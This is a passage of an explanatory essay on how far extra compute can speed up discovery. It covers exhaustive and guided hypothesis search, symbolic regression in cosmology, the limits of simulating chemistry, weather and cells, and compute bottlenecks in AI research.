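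OpenAI has already shown some of this breadth. In September it said that the Navier–Stokes model had solved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can't lie, and a proof that the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, holds for a special class of geometric objects.

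The 722 manuscripts mainly show that the model can be useful in many areas at once. They aren't necessarily 722 discoveries, and the count doesn't measure how hard or important the typical result is. Producing hundreds of manuscripts therefore doesn't make a model hundreds of times better than one that produces a single theorem, and even a thousand modest theorems wouldn't amount to a solution of the mass gap problem.

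Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, got results in bulk without OpenAI's budget. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science, along with proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira checked only part of this work and found no major scientific error in that part. They think a full review would take them months, and they don't claim that all the work is correct or new.

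In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October similarly complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost unreadable papers.

A mathematician who needed a week to assess each of OpenAI's manuscripts would take about 14 years to get through them. A thousand times as many manuscripts would take 14,000 years of expert work. Lean can check the logic where the agents have written a formal proof, but somebody still has to decide which of the 722,000 theorems are worth knowing. A proof checker also can't determine whether the laboratory experiments proposed by Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents would work.

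## Searching all hypotheses, and searching the likely ones

The large groups of agents proved theorems that people had already stated. Nobody can state a new theory of nature in advance, but a computer can search for one by going through possible theories, discarding those that don't fit the data and keeping the simplest of the rest. The set of all candidates, called the hypothesis space, is so large that a trillion times more compute barely helps a blind search. A reasoner that is good at guessing which theories are likely can get much further, until it runs short of evidence.

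### Weighting every program by its length

Solomonoff induction, the theoretical limit on learning from data, treats each theory as a computer program that prints predictions. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes it as combining Occam's razor, which favours simple theories, with Epicurus's principle of keeping every theory that fits the data. Each program gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves it.

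To predict the next bit of data, the reasoner adds up the weights of all the programs whose output matches the data so far. The probability of a 1 is the share of that total belonging to programs that print a 1 next. Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs match. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 five times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the reasoner expects a 0 with 99.9% probability. If the next bit is a 1 instead, the shorter program no longer matches, and the reasoner predicts from the longer one alone.

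This method needs little data. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if a program of l bits generates the data, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most 2 ln 2 × l, or about 1.4 per bit, even if the data go on forever. If the data followed a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the reasoner would make at most about 1,400 mistakes on average.

No computer can carry out this method. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that it has to run every possible program, and some programs never finish. A program that has printed nothing for a billion years might still print the right answer tomorrow, and no general procedure can tell whether it ever will. A computer can get closer to the ideal by running more programs for longer, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations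 to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes, but it can't calculate how close it has come.

### What a trillion times more compute adds

Levin search is a related method that a computer can run. It also tries every program, but it gives a program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time and checks every answer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple version in which the first program runs on every second step, the second program on every second step that remains, and so on. The tenth program gets one step in 1,024. If a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer, Levin search finds the solution in about 2ˡ × t steps.

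The compute required doubles with every bit, so this search belongs in the exponential row of the earlier table of compute requirements. If t stays the same, a thousand times more compute adds 10 bits to the longest program the search can reach, and a trillion times more adds 40 bits, the equivalent of five characters of ordinary text.

How long a hypothesis an exhaustive search can reach also depends on how much compute each test takes. A million operations is roughly enough to try 3,000 parameter settings for a ten-symbol formula on 32 measurements. If each test takes a million operations, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough for 10²⁴ tests, which covers all the hypotheses of about 80 bits.

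| FLOP per test | Longest hypothesis with 10³⁰ FLOP | With 10⁴² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 80 bits | 120 bits |
| 10¹² | 60 bits | 100 bits |
| 10¹⁸ | 40 bits | 80 bits |
| 10²⁴ | 20 bits | 60 bits |

Eighty bits can store ten characters of text, enough for F=GMm/r^2, and 120 bits can store fifteen. A compact language for equations, with an alphabet of eight symbols at three bits each, would fit about 26 symbols into 80 bits and 40 into 120. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe tested a billion hypotheses a second for 100 billion years, the search would cover only hypotheses up to about 357 bits, or 45 bytes, long.

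Trammell gives a more extreme example in response to the idea that enough chips could try every possible AI model. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, even if each parameter is a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a cube whose side length in kilometres is greater than a 1 followed by a trillion zeros. A trillion times more compute would let a blind search cover 40 more of the 10 trillion parameters.

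Developers nevertheless routinely find good parameters for very large models. This works because a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the error, so each training step shows which way to adjust it. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that this doesn't work for the structure of a formula, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a logarithm.

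Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2ˡ. His algorithm searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, then runs the best program it has found. On large problems, its running time is at most about five times the limit proved for the best such program, plus a fixed start-up time. But the start-up time doubles with every bit of the proof. For a proof of only 100 bits, his formula gives more than 10³² steps, not counting those needed to check each candidate proof.

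The choice of programming language also matters more for a limited search than for the ideal method. In a language with a single command for general relativity, that theory would be one of the shortest. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translation program, so with enough data the choice stops mattering for the ideal method. But if the translation takes 1,000 bits, a search that stops at 120 bits will miss most of the hypotheses that are short in the other language. Neth (2022) makes a related criticism in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Defenders of the method argue that different versions eventually agree and that computers can approximate it, but Neth points out that the approximations don't always reach agreement.

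### Guessing well

A superintelligent reasoner would guess likely theories, as scientists do, instead of listing every possible one. If each guess has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being the right theory, the reasoner needs about 2ᵏ guesses, however long the theory is.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this for searches that build an answer one step at a time. A guide, such as a neural network, gives a probability to each possible next step. If the answer has d steps and the guide gives the whole sequence a probability π, the algorithm finds it after examining at most d/π steps. For longer answers, this limit grows only in proportion to d, as long as π stays the same.

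The table shows how sensitive the search is to the guide. It assumes a theory of 1,000 symbols and a language model with a trillion parameters, which needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write one attempt.

| Average probability the guide gives each correct symbol | k | Tries | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 bits | 10³⁰¹ | 2 × 10³¹⁶ |
| 90% | 152 bits | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁶¹ |
| 95% | 74 bits | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10³⁷ |
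| 99% | 14.5 bits | 23,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

Choosing blindly among eight options for each of 1,000 symbols would take about 10⁹⁰³ tries. Improving the guide from 95% to 99% reduces the number of tries by a factor of almost 10¹⁸, far more than the factor of 10¹² gained from a trillion times the compute. In a real theory, most symbols would probably be easy to guess and a few would be very hard. If 995 were certain and the other five each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being guessed correctly, the reasoner would need about 10¹⁵ tries.

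A search that always follows the most likely path can fail to find the answer. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree in which one branch has a probability of one half and continues forever without reaching the answer, which lies on another branch with a probability of at most a quarter. A search that always takes the most probable next step never leaves the first branch. Their algorithm instead divides the number of steps in a path by the path's probability and explores the paths with the lowest result first, so a path loses priority as it gets longer. They tested it on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using a neural network to guide the search, and it was competitive with one of the best general planning programs. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the algorithm's guarantee to language models, where each step is a short piece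 of reasoning.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses guided search to improve programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One program it found multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Like Levin search, AlphaEvolve needs a quick test that bad programs can't easily pass.

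### Clues that are mostly wrong

Partial success can help a search even more than a good guide. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) imagine a series of 100 choices between left and right, with 2¹⁰⁰ possible endings, only one of them correct. Halfway along, 1,000 of the junctions carry a clue, but only one of these is on the correct path and the other 999 are misleading.

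A searcher can first find all the clues, then search beyond each one in turn. This takes at most about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ steps, or 2 × 10¹⁸, compared with about 10³⁰ without the clues. Clues that are wrong 99.9% of the time therefore help as much as about 560 billion times the compute.

Additional clues along the path shorten the search further. If a blind search takes T steps, a search with q well-placed clues takes roughly q × T^(1/q) steps at best. Five such clues could cut a search of 10³⁰ steps to about 5 million.

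A useful lemma in mathematics can act as a clue, and so can a theory in physics that explains only some of the facts. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom correctly predicted the colours of light from hydrogen and failed for helium, but it helped physicists find quantum mechanics. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) mentions that Johannes Kepler tried various ovals before finding that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. An oval fits the orbit better than a circle does, so his early attempts brought him closer to the answer.

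But a greedy search can get stuck. Orseau and colleagues warn that methods like the one behind the game-playing program AlphaZero spend most of their time below the first promising point they find. If that point is misleading, the time needed to recover can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Their own method divides the effort among many starting points. This is a good reason for a reasoner with a lot of compute to keep pursuing several less popular theories, even when one theory looks clearly best.

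### When a guide knows only old theories

A reasoner can learn to guess well from theories that worked before. In Desmond's example, the formulas sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same symbols, so a rule that only counts symbols gives them the same score. But physicists describing things that oscillate often add sines together and very rarely put one inside another, so a reasoner that had learned from their equations would favor the sum.

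Desmond tried this on cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion that most cosmologists believe took place within about 10⁻³² seconds of the Big Bang. They don't know the formula for the energy of the field that drove it. A search that rewarded only brevity and a good fit ranked exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) first, where φ is the strength of the field. Desmond considers this formula unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particles. He then trained a guide on a catalogue of almost all the published theories of inflation. With one set of allowed symbols, the top formula was then a constant times the sum of another constant and (log φ)², which is more reasonable and might have a physical basis.

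The trained guide ranks formulas higher when they resemble published ones, so if inflation worked in a way nobody has proposed, the correct formula could rank lower. A similar guide trained on the physics of 1890 would have had the same problem with quantum mechanics. A superintelligent reasoner might know why the old theories worked and when to expect an exception, but it would have to get that knowledge from somewhere, and the record of successful theories is short.

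Some guides rely on general features of the world instead. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) describes a method that first uses a neural network to check the data for symmetries. If the data depend only on the distance between two objects, for example, the search can ignore every formula that treats their positions separately. This works well when the symmetry is exact, but noisy data can make an approximate symmetry look exact, and the search would then exclude the correct formula.

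A reasoner can limit the harm from bad guesses about which hypotheses are likely by giving half its compute to those guesses and half to a search that ignores them. Hutter points out that running two methods side by side, each with half the compute, takes at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Halving the compute for the search through all hypotheses reduces the maximum length it can reach by only one bit.

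### Listing every short formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Most programs evolve a population of formulas, keeping the better ones and mixing their parts, so they can miss the best formula without anyone knowing. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, instead listed every formula up to ten symbols long that could be built from eight distinct symbols: a variable, a free parameter, five operations that combine two numbers, and one that takes a reciprocal.

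Eight symbols can fill ten places in about a billion ways, but most are meaningless, like "+ + x". Bartlett and colleagues found 5.2 million valid formulas, and only 134,234 were left after they removed duplicates such as x + a and a + x.

They scored each formula by its description length, the amount of information needed to write down the formula, its parameters and its errors in fitting the data. A longer formula scores better only if it saves more information in describing the errors than it adds by being longer. If there are eight symbols and each takes the same amount of information to write, every extra symbol has to make the data at least eight times more probable.

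They applied this to the expansion of the universe. The standard description is the Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity. In its simplest form, the square of the expansion rate is a constant for dark energy plus a term for matter, which grows as the cube of 1 + z. The redshift, z, measures how much the universe has expanded since the light left its source. They used two data sets, one of 32 measurements from ageing galaxies and one of 1,590 exploding stars.

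On the galaxies, 38 formulas beat the Friedmann equation, and on the exploding stars, 36 did, which matches the figure of about 40 in their summary. The best formula for the galaxies makes the square of the expansion rate proportional to (1 + z)², and the best for the stars makes it proportional to (1 + z)^(1 + z). Desmond reports that, on this scoring, the best formula is 1,240 times more probable than the Friedmann equation for the galaxies and 136 times more probable for the stars.

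Neither result is a good reason to doubt general relativity. If matter makes up exactly a third of the universe's energy today, (1 + z)^(1 + z) and the Friedmann equation predict expansion rates that differ by 1.3% at a redshift of 0.5, while the galaxy measurements have typical errors of about 20%. The difference grows to 67% at a redshift of 2, but both data sets have few measurements that far away.

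Bartlett and colleagues confirmed this explanation by making artificial data from the Friedmann equation and running the same search. With errors of 20%, the search needed about 1,000 measurements to rank the correct equation first. With errors of 10% it needed a few hundred, and with errors of 5% it needed ten. Searching longer wouldn't have helped with the 32 real measurements, because the correct equation was already on the list.

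Desmond describes the same problem with the motion of stars and gas in galaxies. He and his colleagues tested formulas from a theory that changes the law of motion at very low accelerations instead of assuming dark matter. The search ranked other formulas higher, but it also did so on artificial data generated from one of the theory's own formulas.

### How much further an exhaustive search could go

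A full search of formulas up to ten symbols long takes about 200 hours on a single processor core. Bartlett and colleagues found that listing the formulas takes about 12 times longer for each extra symbol, when there are eight symbols to choose from. At that rate, a thousand times the compute adds nearly three symbols, a million times between five and six, and a trillion times eleven. Desmond writes that even far more compute couldn't extend the search by more than about one symbol, which is too pessimistic for increases this large.

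Some famous formulas fall in this range. At a fixed temperature, Max Planck's law for the light from a hot object takes about 12 symbols, if the list of symbols includes the exponential function. A version of the Friedmann equation with terms for radiation and the curvature of space takes 19. If a core performs 10 billion operations per second, a search a trillion times as large as the original would use about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could deliver in under 100 days. However, its chips are poorly suited to comparing formulas, and the search would need an enormous amount of memory to remove duplicates. Desmond expects better software to raise the limit from 10 symbols to about 13. By the same estimate, doing that with the current software would take about 1,700 times the compute.

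For short formulas, exhaustive search can beat clever guessing. Bartlett and colleagues tested an exhaustive search program against four others on error-free data from an unknown formula. Only theirs found the formula, the bell curve of the normal distribution, which takes seven symbols to write. Two of the others ran for 10 hours on 24 cores and did no better than they had after five hours. In a later comparison, Desmond added a fifth rival, which found the curve but in an unnecessarily complicated form.

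A large language model is also hard to justify for formulas of this length. A model with a trillion parameters would use about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to write one ten-symbol formula. At a million operations per test, the same compute could test 20 million formulas, almost four times the number of valid ones.

There is probably no fast method that always finds the best formula. Virgolin and Pissis proved that finding it is at least as hard as a problem computer scientists already knew to be hard. That problem is to decide whether you can reach a target by adding given whole numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 9 and 20, you can reach 44 but not 43. Virgolin and Pissis turned the numbers into one row of data, made the target the value to predict, and allowed only addition. A formula can then fit the data perfectly if and only if the numbers can add up to the target, so a fast way to find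 the best formula would also solve the hard problem quickly.

This makes symbolic regression "NP-hard". Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. If they are right, no method can find the best formula quickly in every case. But the proof only covers the worst case. The addition puzzle is easy when the numbers are small, and data from nature may rarely be as awkward as the hardest examples. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* extends the result to more complicated formulas, but it also covers only the worst case.

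### More hypotheses need more evidence

Choosing among N equally likely hypotheses takes about log₂N bits of evidence, or 17 bits for the 134,234 different formulas and 80 bits for 10²⁴ hypotheses. As with repeated sampling, a wider search needs a stricter test. A test that wrongly passes one in a thousand false hypotheses would pass about 10²¹ of the 10²⁴ by luck.

A test strict enough for a much larger search needs only modestly more data. Suppose random errors follow a bell curve, and the reasoner wants only about one false theory in the whole search to pass. With 10²⁴ hypotheses, it should require evidence about 10.2 standard errors strong. The threshold rises to 12.6 for a trillion times as many hypotheses. Precision improves with the square root of the number of measurements, so the larger search needs only about 1.5 times as much data.

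Nobody knows that an instrument's errors follow a bell curve that far out. The calculation for 10²⁴ hypotheses counts a result as good evidence if it would occur by chance once in 10²⁴ experiments. If one experiment in a million has a loose cable or a software mistake, a fault of that kind is a far more likely explanation for the result. To rule it out, the reasoner would need to measure the same thing in a different way.

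Blind and guided searches therefore tend to hit different limits. A blind search for a 1,000-bit law would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests, so it would run out of compute long before data. A reasoner with a very good guide might have the right law among its first million guesses but lack the data to pick it out, as with the Friedmann equation.

### Theories within reach

The compute needed to find a new theory by search depends on how many bits the theory adds to what the reasoner already knows. General relativity would take a very large number of bits to describe to a computer with no mathematics, but a small change to one of its equations might take only 60. At a million operations per test, 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough to test every change of up to about 80 bits, and 10⁴² FLOP every change of up to about 120. With that much compute, a reasoner could test the possible small corrections to an established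 theory, including those that physicists consider too ugly to try.

The reasoner could also list every short formula for much of the data that scientists now summarise by eye. Desmond suggests starting with how dark matter is spread around galaxies, because the usual formula has little theoretical justification. With a trillion times the compute, the reasoner could list all single-variable formulas of up to about 21 symbols. Formulas with several variables have more possible symbols at each position, so those lists would stop at shorter formulas.

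Searching takes far more compute when a theory's predictions are hard to calculate. If testing one model of a cell took a simulation of 10²⁴ FLOP, 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough to test only a million models, which could settle 20 yes-or-no questions about how the cell works. A trillion times more compute would settle 60. A cell has thousands of kinds of protein, so the reasoner would have to test the parts separately or already know most of the answers.

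A formula is also only part of a theory. Planck found his law by fitting measurements, and physicists then took about 25 years to develop the quantum mechanics that explains it. An exhaustive search could have produced the formula, but only after someone had chosen which quantities to measure and which symbols to allow. Hutter similarly says that his own algorithm doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Before a search can begin, someone has to decide what the theory should explain and how to recognise success.

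Even with 10⁴² FLOP, a reasoner could not find an idea that needs 200 new bits by blind search. It would need a guide that made the idea likely or a partial success along the way. It could not choose among some other theories because the data don't distinguish between them. Desmond had only three numbers to test theories of inflation against, and the Starobinsky model, one of the best-known theories, ranked 1,272nd in one of his searches. More compute would let him test longer formulas, but he would need new measurements to choose among the ones that already fit.

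## Experiments run inside a computer

A computer can often calculate the result of an experiment that nobody has performed. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and it relies partly on simulations to judge whether its aging weapons still work. Its scientists have some reason to trust those simulations, because they know most of the physics and can check the programs against more than 1,000 earlier explosions. In general, a simulation can replace a physical trial if scientists know the equations, can measure the starting conditions, and can solve the equations in enough detail, though more compute directly helps only with the last of these.

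### Molecules and materials

Physicists have known the basic equation for the electrons in a molecule since 1926, but more compute alone is not enough for chemistry. Electrons repel one another, so a full solution has to describe them all together. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron takes 1,000 numbers to describe, two take a million, and the ten electrons in a water molecule take 10³⁰.

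An exact calculation of a molecule's electrons considers every way of placing them in a chosen set of orbitals, the regions they can occupy. Adding one electron and one orbital makes the number of arrangements about four times larger, so chemists approximate. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the overall density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on a grid of 1,000 points, however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact formula that gives the energy from the density, so chemists use an approximate one. Coupled-cluster theory is more accurate. It starts with each electron moving in the average field of the others, then corrects for the way pairs and triples of electrons avoid each other.

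The starting sizes in this table are round numbers for a demanding calculation today.

| Method | Compute needed | Size today | With 10⁶ times the compute | With 10¹² times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | n³ | 1,000 atoms | 100,000 atoms | 10 million atoms |
| Coupled cluster | n⁷ | 30 atoms | about 220 atoms | about 1,600 atoms |
| Exact | exponential | 20 electrons in 20 orbitals | 30 in 30 | 40 in 40 |

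A millionfold increase in compute adds only ten electrons to an exact calculation. Benzene, with 12 atoms, has 42 electrons, and describing them accurately takes several orbitals per electron.

The choice of method matters because small errors in energy cause large errors in reaction rates. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. An error of three, which is common with DFT, changes it about 160-fold. So a DFT calculation on 100,000 atoms could still be wrong about which of two reactions happens first.

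Better methods can help more than extra compute. For example, distant electrons barely affect each other, and coupled-cluster programs that use this fact can handle far larger molecules than those that don't. These programs work poorly when many electrons are strongly correlated, as in some magnets and metal-containing enzymes.

Neural networks also save compute, because chemists can run the slow calculations once and reuse what the network learns from them. In 2025, Meta and its partners released the results of more than 100 million DFT calculations, which took about 6 billion processor-core hours. A network trained on them can estimate a molecule's energy thousands of times faster than DFT, but it also learns DFT's errors. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, was instead trained on more accurate calculations to learn a better approximation to the exact formula that DFT lacks. Its errors were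 about one kilocalorie per mole on small molecules made of common light elements. With a million times the compute, a reasoner could produce a million times as many accurate training examples, which might be more useful than a single calculation on a molecule seven times larger.

Quantum computers could help simulate strongly correlated electrons because they can store the electrons' combined state directly. They need about two error-free qubits per orbital, or about 80 for 40 orbitals. Real qubits make errors, and correcting those errors may take hundreds or thousands of physical qubits for each reliable one. In October 2025, Google reported that a 65-qubit calculation ran 13,000 times faster than it would on the Frontier supercomputer. That calculation measured how a disturbance spreads through the qubits. Google's related test on real molecules didn't outperform ordinary computers.

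Ordinary methods are improving too. Researchers have long cited the metal cluster in nitrogenase, an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, as a problem that needs a quantum computer. In January 2026, Garnet Chan and colleagues reported estimating the lowest energy of the standard model of this cluster to within about one kilocalorie per mole on ordinary computers. The exponential row of the table therefore describes one general method, and faster methods may exist for some molecules that seem to belong there.

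### Weather and the limits of prediction

Weather forecasters also know the main equations. They divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how the air in each one changes. Halving the distance between grid points takes 16 times the compute, partly because the time steps must be half as long, so that air doesn't cross a whole cell in one step. A million times the compute therefore gives a grid about 32 times finer, as in the engineering simulations of Kokotajlo's Skunkworks.

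The cells in a global forecast could then shrink from 9 kilometres wide to about 280 metres, small enough to show individual thunderclouds that forecasters now have to approximate. A trillion times the compute would shrink the cells to 9 metres. The smallest swirls of air are about a millimetre across, and resolving all of them would take nearly 10²⁸ times the compute of the original forecast.

Finer cells would improve forecasts for tomorrow, but do much less for those a month ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow by roughly the same factor in each period of time. If errors double every T days, a forecast remains useful for

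T × log₂(largest acceptable error / error at the start)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would add 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would add 40. Extra compute can't supply this precision. It can follow the consequences of a measurement more accurately, but it can't work out details that the instruments missed.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied chaos for the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that this limits how well any intelligence can predict. One of his examples is pinball, where each collision with a round pin multiplies an error in the ball's position about fivefold. If a player knows the position to within the width of an atom, the error grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. Knowing it a trillion times more precisely, if physics allowed that, would delay an error of that size by only 17 bounces.

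The atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors in small features grow faster. In a simple theory of turbulence, a swirl half as wide changes about 1.6 times as fast. If an error takes ten days to spread from swirls of one size to swirls twice as wide, an error that starts in swirls half the first size takes only 6.3 days longer, and halving the size again adds only 4 more days. The total never exceeds 27 days, however small the swirls that instruments can measure.

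Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, though they aren't certain. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. With those adjustments, the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But the adjustments relied on later weather, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, and AI weather models may understate how fast small errors grow.

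AI models can already forecast the weather with far less compute than conventional systems. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from 40 years of past weather and can produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one AI chip. In tests it beat the leading conventional system on 97% of measures, but it didn't make the weather predictable months ahead.

A reasoner with more compute could run millions of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. That would give better estimates of the chance of a flood, even when nobody can say whether the flood will happen. The reasoner could also avoid relying on chaotic systems in its own designs, just as an engineer who can't predict a pinball's path can put the ball in a tube.

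### When the simulator is wrong

Even a simulation that starts from perfect measurements can give the wrong answer if its equations leave something out. Suppose a simulation of an engine has a 4% error because its cells are too coarse and another 3% because its description of the fuel is wrong. With a common type of method, the first error shrinks with the square of the cell size. A million times the compute would cut the first error to about 0.004%, but the second would stay at 3%.

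These errors become more dangerous when a reasoner uses the simulator to search for the best design. A design can score well because it is good or because its score is too high, and the winner of a large search tends to be both good and overrated. Suppose design quality and simulator error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring design out of a million will score about 6.9 points above average, but only about 3.4 of those points will reflect real quality. The top-scoring design out of a trillion will score about 10 points above average, and about 5 of those will reflect real quality.

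In that example, searching further still helps, but it can make things worse if the simulator has rare but serious faults. Suppose one design in a million triggers a fault that gives it an impossibly high score. A search of 1,000 designs will almost certainly miss the fault and return a fairly good design. A search of a trillion will find about a million designs with faulty scores, all ranked above every design that works. Karl Sims ran into this kind of problem in the early 1990s, when some of the virtual creatures he evolved moved by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

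A reasoner could test its best designs in a second simulator that uses different methods, since the two are unlikely to have the same programming mistake. This works less well for errors caused by undiscovered physics, which both simulators would leave out.

### What cell models leave out

Missing knowledge is a bigger problem in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of chemical units, often almost as accurately as a laboratory measurement. It could learn to do this because biologists had spent decades measuring well over 100,000 protein structures. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules. But knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to predict how much of it a cell will make, or whether blocking it will help a patient.

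Calculating a cell's behaviour from the motion of its atoms would avoid some of these gaps, but it would require an enormous number of steps in sequence, because each step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second. At a million steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest purpose-built machines, a process that lasts a thousandth of a second takes about 12 days to simulate. Simulating 20 minutes, the time some bacteria take to divide, would take about 38,000 years. Extra chips could handle more atoms, but wouldn't make the steps much faster.

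Modellers therefore simulate whole cells as chemical reactions, so they need to know what the reactions are. In 2016, biologists built a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest a cell can live with. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did. Researchers have since worked out what some of them do, but no amount of compute would have let a modeller include a reaction that nobody had described. A reasoner might guess some functions by comparing genes across species, as biologists already do, but would then need to test its guesses.

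AI models trained directly on measurements from cells don't need a list of reactions, but so far they have had trouble predicting what happens when someone changes a cell. A 2025 comparison in *Nature Methods* tested several large models on the effects of switching genes on or off. None did better than very simple methods, such as assuming that the effect of changing two genes is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. More compute could help if the models are too small, but not if the data cover too few kinds of change.

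### When the experiment is a calculation

In AI research, a training run is a real experiment run entirely inside a computer. Researchers study the resulting model directly, so they don't need a simulator that could be wrong about it. But they often test an idea on a small model to predict how it will work on a large one, and some ideas that help at one size don't help at another. To be sure an idea works on a large model, they have to test it near full size, so compute can limit the number of experiments even when ideas are plentiful.

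Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that companies could have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He would also reserve some chips for experiments. If he reserved 10 million, each researcher would have a tenth of a chip, and an experiment on 1,000 chips would use the shares of 10,000 researchers.

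OpenAI may already be seeing a mild version of this. Naam contrasts a 124-fold rise in OpenAI's token use per researcher with only a 1.6-fold rise in experiments. The first figure comes from OpenAI and, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, describes the typical research employee since December. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

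OpenAI also notes that its available compute grew significantly, so agents may not account for all of the 1.6-fold rise in experiments. By its figures, its computing capacity, measured in electric power, grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. At those rates, capacity per employee would grow at most 1.5-fold a year and might not grow at all. Only the top of that range comes close to the rise in experiments, and the figures cover different periods, so they don't show how much of the rise came from extra compute.

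OpenAI gave more direct evidence that chips are scarce when it restricted work on its Astra model in August. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. They seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting.

But human attention is also scarce. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that OpenAI's agents needed help on 14% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for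 three months, and the median answer was 30%. They should have been unwilling to give up any if compute were the only thing holding them back.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

A clever researcher can get by with fewer experiments by choosing them well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this goes. They used a standard economic formula for research effort F, which combines research compute K with labour L:

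F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace it. The table assumes the two start out equally important and shows the effect of multiplying labour by a million while compute stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times at most |
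| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2.58 | about 320,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much labour and compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, companies should switch heavily towards compute as it gets cheaper relative to wages. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute.

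Another version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so it divides research compute by the compute used to train a leading model. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

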